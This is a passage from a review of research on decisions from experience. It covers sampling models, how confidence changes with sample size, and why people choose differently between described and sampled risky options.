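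Hof and colleagues object that CHASE takes its weights from prospect theory without explaining where they come from. CHASE also has no rule for switching between options, so it makes no predictions about rounds.

### Choosing from memory

In CHASE, an outcome changes the preference only when it appears. Gonzalez and Dutt propose instead that people remember individual outcomes and decide by recalling them. Their instance-based learning model stores each outcome with the button it came from, such as "right, 4". Its equations come from ACT-R, a general theory of human memory and thinking.

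Before each draw, a simulated participant repeats their last choice of button with a fixed probability, called inertia. Otherwise they pick the button with the higher blended value, which is the sum of its remembered outcomes, each multiplied by its probability of coming to mind:

V = Σ pᵢxᵢ

The probability pᵢ depends on the outcome's activation, Aᵢ:

pᵢ = exp(Aᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(Aⱼ/τ), where Aᵢ = ln Σ (t − tᵢ)⁻ᵈ + noise

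The sum inside the logarithm runs over every time tᵢ when the person saw that outcome. Each sighting adds to the activation, and older sightings add less. The decay parameter d sets how fast memories fade, and τ grows with the amount of noise in memory.

In the example, with ACT-R's typical decay of .5 and noise parameter of .45, τ is about .64. If we leave out the random noise term and the invented high outcome that the model starts with to encourage exploration, the 32 has a .03 probability of coming to mind after the twentieth draw. The gamble's blended value is then about 1.0, so the person takes the sure 3. If the 32 had come on the gamble's last draw, its probability would be .10 and the blended value 3.2, just enough for the person to choose the gamble. Both samples have the same average, so the choices differ only because the 32 is more likely to come to mind when it was drawn recently.

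The model uses the same equations to predict which button people sample and which they finally choose. It does not explain psychologically why people stop sampling, so Gonzalez and Dutt draw the number of samples at random from a distribution fitted to real sample sizes, with a median of 17 for the Haifa data and 9 for the tournament.

They argued that the model works equally well for tasks where every draw pays, because people behave alike in those tasks and in the sampling paradigm. In both, the average rate of switching falls over time, as if people first explore and then settle on a favourite. Hills and Hertwig replied in *Two Distinct Exploratory Behaviors in Decisions From Experience* (2012) that the fall in the sampling paradigm is an illusion caused by averaging over people, because those who switch a lot tend to stop early. Suppose one person switches after every draw and stops after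 six, and another switches after one draw in ten and stops after forty. Neither changes their behaviour, but the average rate among people still sampling falls from 55% to 10%.

To remove this effect, Hills and Hertwig divided each person's search into ten equal parts. The average switching rate then stayed about the same throughout. When they compared the first and last quarters of each search in the Haifa data, 23 people switched less at the end and 22 switched more. In the tournament data, the numbers were 18 and 20. In the task where every draw paid, 98 of 100 people switched less at the end.

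This is a problem for the model because a growing difference between the blended values should lead people to favour one button while they sample. Because the number of draws is random in the model, it also can't reproduce the finding that frequent switchers stop sooner. Hills and Hertwig accept that the model predicts final choices at least as well as any rival they know of, but they dispute its account of the search.

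### Which models give a confidence value

None of these models yields a confidence value as it stands. The heuristics produce only a choice, CHASE and the strategies of Hof and colleagues also produce a number of draws, and instance-based learning also produces a sequence of draws. The ideal learner and the model in *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* do include a measure of confidence.

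With an extra assumption, a researcher could derive confidence from a quantity in each model, such as the difference between two averages, the margin in rounds won, the size of the preference, or the gap between two blended values. The choice of quantity affects how predicted confidence changes with sample size. The difference between the sample averages tends to shrink with more draws, as the amplification effect fades, so confidence based on averages would fall as people sample more. The difference between the totals grows instead. For the gamble for 32 and a sure 3, it averages about 21 with seven draws per button and about 55 with fifty, so confidence based on CHASE's accumulated preference would rise if the person had planned the number of draws. If the person stops at a threshold, the preference ends up at or just past it however long the search took, so confidence would hardly depend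 on sample size.

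## What experiments find about confidence and sample size

With an added assumption about confidence, the models in the previous section could predict that confidence rises, stays the same or falls as people draw more. Experiments have found all three. Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers ask. Some ask how confident people are in a choice, others ask how confident they are in an estimate, and a few ask how difficult a choice was or how accurate a prediction will be. Studies also differ in who sets the number of draws, which matters because when people stop once they feel sure, their confidence determines their sample size.

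### Larger samples that raise confidence

The clearest rise in confidence with sample size comes from a task with no lotteries. In *Human confidence judgments reflect reliability-based hierarchical integration of contextual information*, Schustek, Hyafil and Moreno-Bote (2019) asked 24 people to imagine an airplane carrying an unknown mix of "red" and "blue" passengers. Participants saw a small sample of the passengers as coloured dots, all on one screen, and decided which colour was in the majority on the whole plane. The experimenters set the number of dots. Participants answered by moving a line along a bar, closer to one end the more confident they were. After each answer they learned whether they were right, but not how confident they should have been.

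If two thirds of the dots in a sample are blue, an ideal learner with a uniform prior should be 69% sure of a blue majority after 3 dots, 77% after 6 and 87% after 12. Participants' confidence in a blue majority followed this pattern, rising with the share of blue dots and rising more steeply in larger samples. The correlation between sample size and steepness was .31 across the group, and 21 of the 24 participants showed the effect individually.

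Schustek and colleagues also checked whether participants used a shortcut. Someone who looked only at the share of blue dots would be equally sure after 4 blue dots out of 6 and after 8 out of 12, but participants weren't. Someone who subtracted the red dots from the blue ones would be equally sure after 4 out of 6 and after 10 out of 18, because blue leads by two both times, whereas the ideal learner is 77% sure in the first case and 68% sure in the second. If participants had relied on the difference, the steepness would have grown linearly with sample size, but it grew more and more slowly, as it does for the ideal learner.

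In a second experiment, five planes in a row landed in a city where an event attracted more passengers of one colour. Participants had to infer that colour from the planes they had already seen. Earlier planes affected their confidence about the current plane more when they had seen larger samples from those earlier planes.

Confidence can also rise with sample size when items appear one after another. Vickers's *Where Does the Balance of Evidence Lie with Respect to Confidence?* reviews six experiments in which people judged sequences. In a typical task of this type, a person watches two lamps and decides which is set to flash more often. In four of the experiments, the experimenter varied the length of the sequences, and people were more confident after longer ones.

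Vickers explains this by the balance of evidence. A person keeps a running total for each answer, and their confidence depends on the difference between the totals when they decide. Two of the experiments used items that favoured the correct answer 57% of the time, so its expected lead grew by .57 − .43 = .14 per item. It would be 1.4 after ten items and 7 after fifty.

People's confidence in their estimates can also rise with experience in a task with payoffs. In *Confidence modulates exploration and exploitation in value-based learning*, Boldt, Blundell and De Martino (2019) gave 21 people two buttons that paid between 0 and 100 points, in blocks of 20 to 60 trials. In three quarters of the trials, the computer picked a button at random and showed an outcome. Participants then estimated that button's average payoff and rated their confidence in the estimate, from "guessing" to "very confident".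 The average rating rose from .36 early in a block to .58 late in it. The estimates also improved, from 11 points off in the first half of a block to 8 in the second.

In the remaining trials, participants chose a button and rated their confidence in the choice. They were more confident if they had given the chosen button a high estimate and the other button a low one. They were also more confident if they were surer of their estimate for either button. Confidence in the estimate for the chosen button mattered about as much as the estimate itself (standardised coefficients of .33 and .30).

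### Larger samples that make no difference

Olschewski and Scheibehenne had people estimate averages from 4, 6, 16 or 24 numbers and found no rise in confidence with larger samples. In the first experiment, 56 people in Geneva bet 1 to 5 Swiss francs that their estimate was within 5 points of the true average, then stated their probability of winning. This probability fell by about 7 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the standard deviation of the numbers. It fell by about 1 percentage point for every 10 extra draws, which is not reliably different from zero. The bets showed the same pattern, as did those of 108 people in an online replication.

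An ideal learner would have become more confident with the extra draws. If the standard deviation is 20, the estimate has a standard error of 10 after four draws and 4.1 after 24, so the probability that it is within 5 points of the true mean rises from 38% to 78%. Averaged over the four standard deviations in the experiment, this probability rises from 55% to 81%.

The participants weren't necessarily wrong to ignore sample size, though. Olschewski and Scheibehenne used only sequences whose averages were very close to the true average, so four numbers were about as informative as 24. Participants' estimates were no more accurate after 24 numbers, and they were no more confident in them. But they had no way of knowing that the sequences had been selected this way. With ordinary random draws, short samples would have misled them much more often, and people who ignored sample size would have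 been too confident in estimates based on four numbers.

Boldt and colleagues also found no reliable rise in confidence in their second experiment, with 30 people. They reversed the proportions, so participants chose a button in three quarters of the trials and rated their confidence in their estimates in the rest. Confidence in an estimate fell when the button's past outcomes had varied more, but after accounting for this, the researchers found no reliable effect of a trial's position in its block. Position may be a poor measure of sample size here, because participants saw outcomes only from the buttons they chose, and by any given trial they may have seen many from one button and only a few from the other.

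### Larger samples that lower confidence

In the evidence closest to the sampling paradigm, however, more experience led to less confidence. *Confidence and the description–experience distinction* (Lejarraga and Lejarraga, 2020) found this in the third of three preregistered experiments, which looked only at decisions from experience. The first two compared people who learned about risky options from descriptions with people who learned from experience. The description group was more confident in both their information and their choice.

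People are understandably more confident after reading a description, because it gives them the exact probabilities. The fall in confidence with more experience is harder to explain, because larger samples are statistically more reliable.

Among the 265 students in Hertwig and Pleskac's study, those who drew more samples found their choices harder, and so did those who only read summaries of longer searches. The readers' median difficulty rating was 2 out of 6 for long searches and 1 for short ones.

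Hertwig and Pleskac also tested whether people who sample less have stronger preferences, measured by how far the share of people choosing an option was from 50%. In 9 of the 12 problems, the choices of people who drew fewer samples were more one-sided, and the average difference was 6 percentage points. In the Basel studies, the average distance from 50% was 18 points at low stakes and 8.8 points at high stakes, where people drew three times as many samples.

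These are indirect measures of confidence. Someone may find a choice easy because they don't care about it, and 80% of a group can choose the same option without anyone feeling sure. But the results fit Lejarraga and Lejarraga's finding.

In Pitz (1967), *Sample size, likelihood, and confidence in a decision*, people chose between two possibilities after 3, 9 or 19 items of information and rated their confidence. When the likelihood of the items (their total support for each answer) was constant, people were less confident after larger samples. Pitz noted that studies in which people revised their confidence step by step had found the reverse.

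For the earlier button that pays 4 on either 80% or 20% of draws, holding the likelihood constant means keeping the same lead of 4s over 0s. Three 4s and no 0s, six 4s and three 0s, and eleven 4s and eight 0s all give odds of 64 to 1 that the button is the 80% kind, so an ideal learner would be equally confident after each of these samples of 3, 9 and 19 draws.

This changes if the learner doesn't know which two percentages are possible. With a uniform prior, the probability that the button pays 4 more than half the time is 94% for the sample of 3, 83% for the sample of 9 and 75% for the sample of 19. People who don't fully believe the percentages an experimenter gives them could reasonably become less confident as the sample grows, even though the odds based on those percentages stay constant.

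### A shrinking difference between the options

Amplification could explain a fall in confidence if people pay more attention to the strength of evidence than to its weight. Tversky summarises studies he ran with Griffin in which people used a random sample to judge the probability of a hypothesis, such as that a coin is biased towards heads. Their estimates were too high when the sample was small and one-sided, and too low when it was large and only moderately one-sided.

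By itself, this bias should make confidence rise too slowly with sample size. The bias makes confidence fall only if the evidence also looks weaker in larger samples, which the amplification effect causes. The table shows this for the choice between a .1 chance of 32 and a sure 3. Multiplying the difference by the square root of the number of draws gives a rough measure of how much confidence it justifies, because the standard error shrinks with that square root.

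| Draws from each button | Average observed difference | Difference × √draws |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.07 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 2.29 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 1.69 | 7.6 |
| 50 | 1.09 | 7.7 |

Between 7 and 50 draws per button, the observed difference falls by almost two thirds, but the confidence it justifies hardly changes. The options are so close in value that most of the observed difference is sampling error, and that error shrinks at the same rate as the estimate becomes more precise. So even someone who weighed the sample size correctly would gain little confidence from the 43 extra draws, and anyone who gave it too little weight would lose confidence.

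Hertwig and Pleskac's data give this some support. Participants whose samples exaggerated the true difference found their choices easier, with a median difficulty of 2 compared with 3 for everyone else. But the correlation between the observed difference and difficulty was only −.12 among samplers and −.22 among people who read summaries, so other factors must explain most of how difficult a choice feels.

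Amplification also helps to reconcile the airplane experiment with the lottery experiments. Schustek and colleagues compared small and large samples with the same share of blue dots, so the evidence differed only in weight, not strength. In a lottery experiment, the true options stay the same, but the observed difference between them usually shrinks as people draw more. The same person's confidence can therefore rise with sample size in the airplane experiment and fall with it in a lottery experiment.

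The airplane participants seemed to use sample size better than Griffin and Tversky's participants did. Those in the airplane task could see the whole sample at once, and Schustek and colleagues deliberately described the task in everyday terms instead of mathematical ones. Either difference could have made sample size easier to take into account.

### Outcomes that turn up late

A gamble can look like a sure thing in a small sample until its other outcome appears. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Decision Environment and Confidence in Experiential Risky Choice*, had people choose between two options they learned about from experience, with feedback about either one option or both. Confidence dropped sharply when people discovered an outcome they hadn't expected. People were also more confident when one option was safe than when both were risky, and when the safer option had the higher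 expected value.

Boldt and colleagues found the same type of drop for estimates. The further an outcome was from a participant's previous estimate, the more their confidence in the estimate fell. This correlation was negative for 20 of the 21 participants and statistically reliable for 16.

They argue that this goes against Bayesian reasoning, in which every new observation should make an estimate more precise. That is true if the learner already knows how much the payoffs vary. A learner who doesn't know can reasonably become less sure after a surprise, because it suggests that the payoffs vary more than they thought. In the earlier example, an ideal learner's estimate became slightly less precise when a 0 followed seven 4s.

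Late discoveries can lower average confidence even for someone who reasons perfectly. Consider again the learner who thinks there is an even chance that a button always pays 4, and otherwise has no idea how often it does. The button actually pays 4 with probability .8, and the alternative is a sure 3. If we average over all possible samples, this learner's confidence in the option that looks better is:

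| Draws from the button | Average confidence | Chance of having seen a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 36% |
| 4 | 82% | 59% |
| 7 | 76% | 79% |
| 20 | 76% | 99% |

The learner is very sure after a few 4s, because a button that always pays 4 would be clearly better than a sure 3. Then a 0 turns up and they realise the choice is close. Their confidence eventually rises again once they have sampled enough to see that the gamble is worth more, but this takes far more draws than most participants make.

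The fall in confidence depends on the participant's suspicion about the button. An experimenter could remove the fall by telling participants which outcomes are possible, as in the airplane task, where everyone knew that passengers were either red or blue. Confidence would rise instead if a gamble usually paid too little to look attractive and had a rare outcome that made it look even worse. The first bad outcome would then confirm what the participant already thought and make them surer of the other option.

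### Variable payoffs and imprecise averages

Payoffs may also seem more variable in longer samples. In the online replication, Olschewski and Scheibehenne asked participants to choose which of seven histograms best matched the numbers they had seen. They chose histograms with more spread after longer samples, by about one step on the seven-step scale for every 20 extra draws, although the true spread was unrelated to sample size.

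The statistics of small samples probably contribute to this. Without a correction for sample size, the standard deviation of four numbers is on average about 87% of the true one, compared with 98% for 24 numbers. The uncorrected standard deviation predicted participants' choices of histogram slightly better than the corrected one.

People are less confident when the values they have experienced vary more. *Confidence in Evaluations and Value-Based Decisions Reflects Variation in Experienced Values* reports two preregistered experiments in which manipulating this variability affected confidence. The same relation appeared in a third experiment on real foods, which used participants' own reports of how variable their experience had been, and in Boldt and colleagues' second experiment, which used buttons that award points.

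But the misperception is too small to make confidence fall if people take account of sample size. One step on the histogram scale increases the standard deviation by a third to a half. Going from 4 draws to 24 reduces the standard error to 41% of its original value, or to about 61% if the payoffs also seem 50% more variable. Longer samples should therefore still raise estimate confidence, but by less than they would without the misperception. They would lower it only if people responded to the spread of the numbers and mostly ignored how many there were.

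Imprecise averaging explains confidence that stays flat better than confidence that falls. Olschewski and Scheibehenne expected long sequences to be harder to average, but sample size had no reliable effect on the size of participants' errors in either study. The errors grew with the spread of the numbers.

In the pairs of sequences with equal standard errors, one sequence was short with little spread and the other was longer with more. Participants gave themselves a 58% chance of winning after the short sequences and 46% after the long ones, and they won 60% and 42% of their bets. The analysis of all the sequences shows that the difference in confidence comes from the spread, although these pairs alone could suggest that more evidence lowers confidence.

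Participants seem to know something about their own imprecision. Olschewski and Scheibehenne found that models of how people bet predicted the bets better if they included lower confidence for estimates further from the true average. This held for every version they tried, including one that allowed for people's dislike of risk. Sequences of more than 24 numbers might still be harder to average, and so might draws from two buttons at once, which these experiments didn't include.

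### People who stop when they feel sure

The experiments that Vickers reviews test selection most directly, because they included both ways of ending a sequence. When the experimenter set the length, confidence rose with the number of items. When people could watch until they were ready to decide, those who took longer were less confident, even if the difficulty was nominally the same on every trial.

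This is another case of the selection problem. People who see mixed evidence watch for longer and are still less sure when they decide. Vickers also reports that people were less confident when their answers were wrong, which fits the same explanation because wrong answers usually come with mixed evidence.

People can also become more confident by setting themselves a higher standard. Vickers describes an earlier experiment with J. Packer in which people were told to be either fast or accurate. When told to be accurate, they took longer, made fewer mistakes and were more confident.

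People who sample for longer don't always require stronger evidence before deciding. In McCaughey and Fiedler's *Adapting Information Search through Subjective Confidence and Accumulated Evidence*, 168 people in two experiments sampled as long as they liked, made a decision and rated their confidence. In one experiment, some participants received misleadingly negative feedback during a trial phase. They then sampled more than the others but were less confident, although the evidence they had when they stopped was about equally strong. In the other, people sampled more when a decision was important, but ended up with no stronger evidence and no more confidence.

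In both groups of the feedback experiment, people with stronger evidence were more confident, but the group that received negative feedback needed more evidence to reach the same confidence. A researcher who compared only the two groups' sample sizes and final confidence would find that the group with larger samples was less confident, and might wrongly conclude that the extra samples lowered its confidence.

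In *Self-Reported Uncertainty in Decision-from-Experience Sampling*, Faipò and Figner asked 137 people several times, as they sampled from pairs of lotteries, how uncertain they were. After five draws, people who were less certain of the averages went on to draw more in that problem. Uncertainty about the lotteries' other characteristics made no reliable difference.

However, selection can't explain the drops in confidence that Boldt and colleagues found after a surprise, because those are changes within one person from one outcome to the next. It also doesn't explain why Pitz's participants were less sure after 19 items than after 3 when the likelihood was the same.

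### How accurate people's confidence is

Confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often people are right, so that someone who says they are 70% sure is right 70% of the time. On average, the participants in Geneva gave themselves a 52.1% chance of winning their bets, and they won 51.6% of them.

A person who answered "52%" every time would have done just as well on this measure. Unlike that person, the participants were more confident in the bets they were more likely to win, but their answers were too close to 50%. For types of sequence where they won less than half their bets, they estimated a 43% chance of winning and won 31%. For types where they won more than half, they estimated 62% and won 72%.

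In the airplane task, people's confidence also correlated strongly (.81) with the probability that their answer was correct. This shows that they knew which answers to trust more, but not that their percentages were right, because someone who is always 20 points too sure can still have a perfect correlation.

Griffin and Tversky's account predicts when people will be overconfident or underconfident. Tversky uses it to reconcile two older sets of findings. In experiments by Ward Edwards and colleagues, people updated their beliefs too cautiously, usually after seeing large samples with moderate differences. Tversky and Kahneman had found that researchers were too sure that an experimental result would replicate, in cases with fairly strong effects and small samples. Paying too much attention to the strength of the evidence would lead to both mistakes.

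Tversky reports the same pattern for predictions about people. Participants predicted whether they would cooperate in a series of games, and whether someone they had just met would. They were overconfident about the stranger, whom they knew little about, and slightly underconfident about themselves.

If this applies to lotteries, people should tend to be overconfident when they choose after a few one-sided draws and underconfident when they choose after many mixed draws. Small, one-sided samples are common in the sampling paradigm, where people often miss the rare outcome. But this prediction comes from other tasks, and the difficulty ratings can't test it because there is no correct level of difficulty.

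In *Better calibration when predicting from experience (rather than description)*, Camilleri and Newell (2019) studied confidence in predictions by giving people information about two options that performed equally well on average, one with steady results and the other with variable ones. Some participants saw the individual results one after another, and others saw a summary of the distribution. Across three experiments, people who saw the summary tended to be overprecise, meaning they believed their predictions were more accurate than they were, while people who saw the individual results were underprecise.

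Camilleri and Newell think that people who saw the individual results learned more about the spread of outcomes, because each new result gave them a chance to notice a wrong prediction. Lejarraga and Lejarraga's description groups were also more confident. Together, the findings suggest that descriptions may raise confidence by more than the extra information justifies, although predicting a result and choosing a lottery are different tasks.

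Measured confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* describes earlier work in which people gave ranges they thought would contain the true answer. Their 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges were about right and their 50% ranges were too wide, so the same people could look overprecise, well calibrated or underprecise depending on the confidence level requested. Comparing groups that answered the same question is more reliable than judging whether people in general are overconfident.

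Calibration can also change as people learn. In *Overconfidence among beginners*, learners started out modest but became overconfident after a little experience. Their confidence then levelled off while their performance continued to improve, and later began to rise again. An experiment that compares only two sample sizes could therefore find that confidence rises or stays the same, depending on which two were chosen.

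### When confidence rises, stays flat or falls

How confidence changes as the sample grows depends largely on what stays the same. The table combines the experimental results with the calculations above, and its last column gives the source of support for each row. The row about nearly equal options has the least direct support, because the experiment behind it measured difficulty, not confidence.

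| Situation | Confidence as the sample grows | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The same share of the evidence favours one answer | Rises | Schustek and colleagues |
| The experimenter sets the length, and the items tend to favour one answer | Rises | Vickers |
| People keep seeing outcomes from both buttons and estimate their averages | Rises, with drops after surprises | Boldt and colleagues |
| Extra draws don't make estimates more accurate | Stays flat | Olschewski and Scheibehenne |
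| The likelihood of the evidence is the same in small and large samples | Falls | Pitz |
| The options are nearly equal, and people give sample size too little weight | Falls | Hertwig and Pleskac, for difficulty |
| An unexpected outcome turns up | Drops at that point | Li and colleagues |
| People stop when they feel sure, and the evidence varies | Lower after longer searches | Vickers |

The standard sampling paradigm combines several conditions under which confidence can fall as people sample more. The options usually have nearly the same expected value, participants don't know which outcomes are possible, and they decide for themselves when to stop. Lower confidence after longer searches in this task is therefore not strong evidence that people misunderstand sample size. If the experimenter set the number of draws, told participants which outcomes were possible and used options that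 differed clearly in value, we should expect choice confidence to rise with the number of draws.

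## Why described and sampled options are chosen differently

In Haifa, the choices of people who sampled and people who read the probabilities differed by 36 percentage points on average. Hertwig and colleagues had picked those problems because they would reveal any difference in how people treat rare outcomes, so the figure doesn't show how large the description-experience gap usually is. It doesn't show what causes the gap either. Samplers see too few rare outcomes, but they may also forget some of what they saw, weigh it differently, or rely on it less than they would on a stated probability.

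Wulff and colleagues measured the gap in a collection of more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the definition.

### Two definitions of the gap

The simpler definition of the gap is based only on the rare outcome. Researchers expect people who read descriptions to choose the option with the rare outcome more often than samplers do if that outcome is good, and less often if it is bad. The gap is the difference in choice rates, which counts as negative if it goes against the expected direction. In Haifa, the gap is 28 points for the gamble for 32, whose rare outcome is good, and 52 points for the gamble that pays 4 with probability .8, whose rare outcome is bad.

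The other definition uses prospect theory, usually with the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from described lotteries in 1992. The gap is the percentage of readers who chose the option the theory predicts, minus the percentage of samplers who did. With the 1992 parameters, a probability of .1 gets a weight of .19, so the gamble for 32 is worth 3.9 and the sure 3 is worth 2.6. The theory therefore predicts the gamble, and the gap is again 28 points.

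The definitions can disagree when one option is much better than the other. If the choice is between 4 with probability .8 and a sure 2, prospect theory predicts that people will take the gamble, even though its rare outcome is bad. A reader who takes the sure 2 is overweighting the rare outcome under the simpler definition but departing from prospect theory under the other. The two definitions made the same prediction in 67% of cases.

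The gap averages 9.7 points under the simpler definition and appears in 21 of 33 data sets. Under the definition based on prospect theory, it averages 13.4 points and appears in 29 of 35. Wulff and colleagues found slight signs that studies with weak results were missing from the collection, but correcting for this didn't change the averages.

### Where the gap is large

The gap depends mostly on whether one option is a sure payoff. It was about 20 points in risky-safe problems and about 7.5 points in risky-risky problems, where the simpler definition showed almost no gap. Only 28% of the choices in this analysis came from risky-safe problems, so the overall averages are well below what most individual experiments find.

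The gap between described and sampled choices is small when both options are gambles, partly because both may have an unlikely outcome. In the choice between 4 with probability .2 and 3 with probability .25, someone who gives unlikely prizes too little weight will undervalue both options, and the two errors may cancel out. A gap is also harder to detect in these problems, because underweighting and overweighting rare outcomes would lead to the same choice in 40% of them, compared with 13% when one option was safe.

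In risky-safe problems, the gap was larger when the rare outcome was rarer. It also shrank slightly during a session. Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference.

### Putting the observed frequencies into prospect theory

Fox and Hadar argued that samplers may weight probabilities as readers do, but apply the weights to the frequencies they observe. Suppose someone draws seven times from the gamble for 32. With probability .48 they see only 0s, and prospect theory predicts that they will take the sure 3. If they see one 32, its observed frequency of .143 gets a weight of .22, which makes the gamble worth 4.7, and the theory predicts that they will take it. A group of such samplers would therefore choose the gamble about half the time, while the theory predicts that readers will always choose it. The group would seem to underweight the 32, although everyone who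 saw a 32 overweighted its frequency.

Fox and Hadar applied prospect theory to the samples that the Haifa students had drawn and concluded that it fitted the students' choices. They also found that people judge the frequencies they have seen very accurately (their estimates correlated .97 with the observed frequencies), so misjudged frequencies can't explain much of the gap between described and sampled choices.

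The argument works less well for the gamble that pays 4 with probability .8. With the 1992 numbers, the theory predicts that people will take this gamble only if they have seen a 0 on fewer than about 6% of draws. Someone who draws seven times should therefore take it only after seeing no 0s, which happens in 21% of samples. Yet 88% of the Haifa samplers took the gamble. Across the three problems with a rare outcome of probability .2, only 20 of 75 students never saw that outcome. Even if all 20 had been working on this problem, they would make up 80% of its 25 participants, which is still less than the 88% who took the gamble.

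Prospect theory with its 1992 parameter values also predicted the Basel choices no better than averaging the draws did. Explaining samplers' choices therefore requires neither prospect theory nor a special way of weighing experience.

### Giving readers and samplers the same information

If sampling error were the only cause, the gap would disappear once readers and samplers had the same frequencies. Researchers can match the frequencies by changing what either group sees.

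Rakow, Demes and Newell gave readers either the true probabilities or yoked descriptions of other people's samples. The gap between readers' and samplers' choices was 24 points with the true probabilities and 5 or 6 points with the yoked descriptions. The researchers concluded that the gap comes from the difference between the true probabilities and a sample, rather than between reading and sampling.

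Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009) instead made the samples match each option's probabilities. Their participants drew 40 times from each option without replacement, so a gamble with a .1 chance of 32 produced exactly four 32s. The gap was 31 points when people sampled freely, 19 points with these matched samples, and 23 points with matched samples in a second experiment.

The table lists the studies that measured the gap both with the usual sampling error and with less. Hau and colleagues collected the figures.

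| Study | Usual gap | How researchers reduced sampling error | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, 2008 | 27 points | Stakes ten times higher | 13 points |
| Basel, 2008 | 27 points | 100 draws required | 15 points |
| Rakow, Demes and Newell | 24 points | Yoked descriptions | 5 to 6 points |
| Ungemach, Chater and Stewart | 31 points | Matched samples | 19 points |

In these studies, sampling error accounts for about 40% to 80% of the gap. The highest estimate comes from yoked descriptions, which can shrink the gap whether or not people treat descriptions and samples alike. If a sampler never saw the 32, the reader chooses between 0 for sure and 3 for sure, and almost everyone in both groups takes the 3. Hau and colleagues also used yoked descriptions and found a gap of 10 points. The drawback of the other methods is that people must draw a fixed number of times and can't decide when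 to stop.

If sampling error explains the gap, the gap should also shrink as samples grow. Hau and colleagues had people choose after 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50 draws, and the gap was 24, 23, 23, 21 and 20 points respectively. Sampling error fell by two thirds from 5 to 50 draws, but the gap fell by only a sixth.

A habit of repeating the first choice explains little of the remaining gap. Participants made the same choice as the time before in 84% of cases. But someone who always picked the option with the higher sample average would have done so in 79% of cases, because each new sample includes the earlier draws.

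Wulff and colleagues avoided these special methods by selecting trials in which the observed frequencies happened to be close to the true probabilities. They counted a sample as accurate if the frequency of the non-zero outcome was within 10% of its true probability, such as 9% or 11% for a probability of .1. Only 3,681 of 41,223 trials qualified, but they still showed a gap, as did five of the six problems with at least 40 accurate trials.

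This test has its own selection problem. A sample of fewer than ten draws can't produce a frequency between 9% and 11%, so the accurate trials for a gamble with a .1 chance come from people who sampled longer than usual. But small samples should affect these people least, which makes the remaining gap harder to attribute to sampling error.

The gap averaged 14.8 points across 11 comparisons designed to reduce or remove sampling error. Individual results ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points, and the methods and problems differed enough that the average is only a rough guide.

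### Outcomes that samplers don't know about

People who read a description also know which outcomes are possible. Samplers don't know that a button can pay 32 if they have seen it pay only 0, or that a button always pays 3 just because every draw so far has been a 3.

Students at UCLA drew ten times from each option, and some then saw a list of every possible outcome before they chose. The list made a large difference to students who had never drawn the rare outcome. Those who saw it chose much like students who had drawn that outcome, although the list gave no probabilities. The list made no difference to students who had already seen every outcome.

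The same kind of information affects how often people choose the sure payoff. In the choice between 4 with probability .8 and a sure 3, 28% of samplers chose the 3 when the buttons were blank, and 60% did when the buttons were labeled "4 or 0" and "3". Samplers are also less willing to trust a run of 3s if they have just worked on a problem in which both buttons sometimes paid 0. After such a problem, 29% chose the 3, compared with 73% of those who saw the problem with the sure 3 first.

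This could be one reason the gap is largest when one option is a sure payoff. Someone who reads "3 for sure" has no reason to doubt it, while someone who has seen ten 3s in a row may wonder whether the eleventh draw will be different. It also explains why matched samples don't fully close the gap, since they make the frequencies accurate without telling people that they are. But when Hau and colleagues stated the sure payoff in words and had participants sample only the gamble, the gap was still 20 points after 50 draws, so doubts about the sure payoff can't be the whole explanation.

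### Memory and recent draws

Someone who relies mostly on their latest draws is in effect using a smaller sample than the one they drew. For example, if a matched sample of 40 draws contains exactly four 32s in random order, the probability that the last seven draws contain no 32 is .45, almost the same as in a fresh sample of seven. Recency could therefore bring back the sampling error that matching removed.

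The evidence for recency was mixed before Wulff and colleagues pooled the data. Of 21 earlier results, ten showed that later draws mattered more, nine showed no difference and two showed that earlier draws mattered more. Later draws predicted choices better only when people decided for themselves when to stop, which explains much of the disagreement. The same pattern held in four data sets where a computer kept the frequencies close to the true probabilities.

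If fading memory caused the recency effect, the effect should have been stronger in the fixed samples, which were longer on average and gave people more to forget. Optional stopping fits the results better, because it can make late draws look important even when people remember the early ones. Shortly before the end, people who stopped freely also began drawing more and more often from the option they were about to choose. But Wulff and colleagues point out that optional stopping can't by itself make people underweight rare outcomes. Several experiments with matched and fixed samples found a gap of 15 to 20 points without any general recency effect, so recency isn't necessary for the gap and probably adds little to it.

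Hau and colleagues tested memory more directly by letting a group of 40 people see all their earlier draws on the screen whenever they chose. These people made almost the same choices as those who had to remember their draws. The only reliable difference was for gambles with a .9 chance of winning, where the choices of people who could see their draws were even further from those of people who read descriptions of the gambles.

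### How much weight rare outcomes get

The remaining possibility is that people really do give rare outcomes less weight when they have seen them than when they have read about them. To test this, researchers fit prospect theory to samplers' choices and estimate the decision weights. Wulff and colleagues list 32 such analyses:

- 14 found that samplers overweight rare outcomes
- 12 found that they underweight them
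- 3 found that they overweight them, but less than readers do
- 1 found that the weights are about equal to the frequencies
- 2 were inconclusive

Some of this conflict comes from comparing the decision weights with different probabilities. Suppose a gamble pays 32 with probability .1, and a person who sees the 32 once in 20 draws gives it a decision weight of .08. This person underweights the 32 relative to its true probability but overweights it relative to its observed frequency of .05.

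Two analyses of the same data from the Technion Prediction Tournament got different results with different methods. Markant and colleagues, who gave their model the true probabilities, found clear underweighting. Andreas Glöckner and colleagues (2016) found slight overweighting, though less than for described lotteries.

A common formula for the weight of a probability p is:

w(p) = δpᵞ / (δpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ)

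Here δ raises or lowers all the weights, and γ controls how much they depart from the probabilities. If both are 1, the weights equal the probabilities. When γ is below 1, rare outcomes get too much weight, and more so the lower γ is. For example, with δ at 1, a probability of .1 gets a weight of .19 if γ is .66 and .24 if γ is .53.

Kellen, Pachur and Hertwig (2016) estimated those two values of γ, .66 for described lotteries and .53 for sampled ones. Glöckner and colleagues also found lower values for samplers than for readers in three new experiments (.55 compared with .73, .55 compared with .96, and .42 compared with .65). By these estimates, samplers overweight the rare outcomes they have seen more than readers overweight the ones they read about, the opposite of what researchers concluded in 2004.

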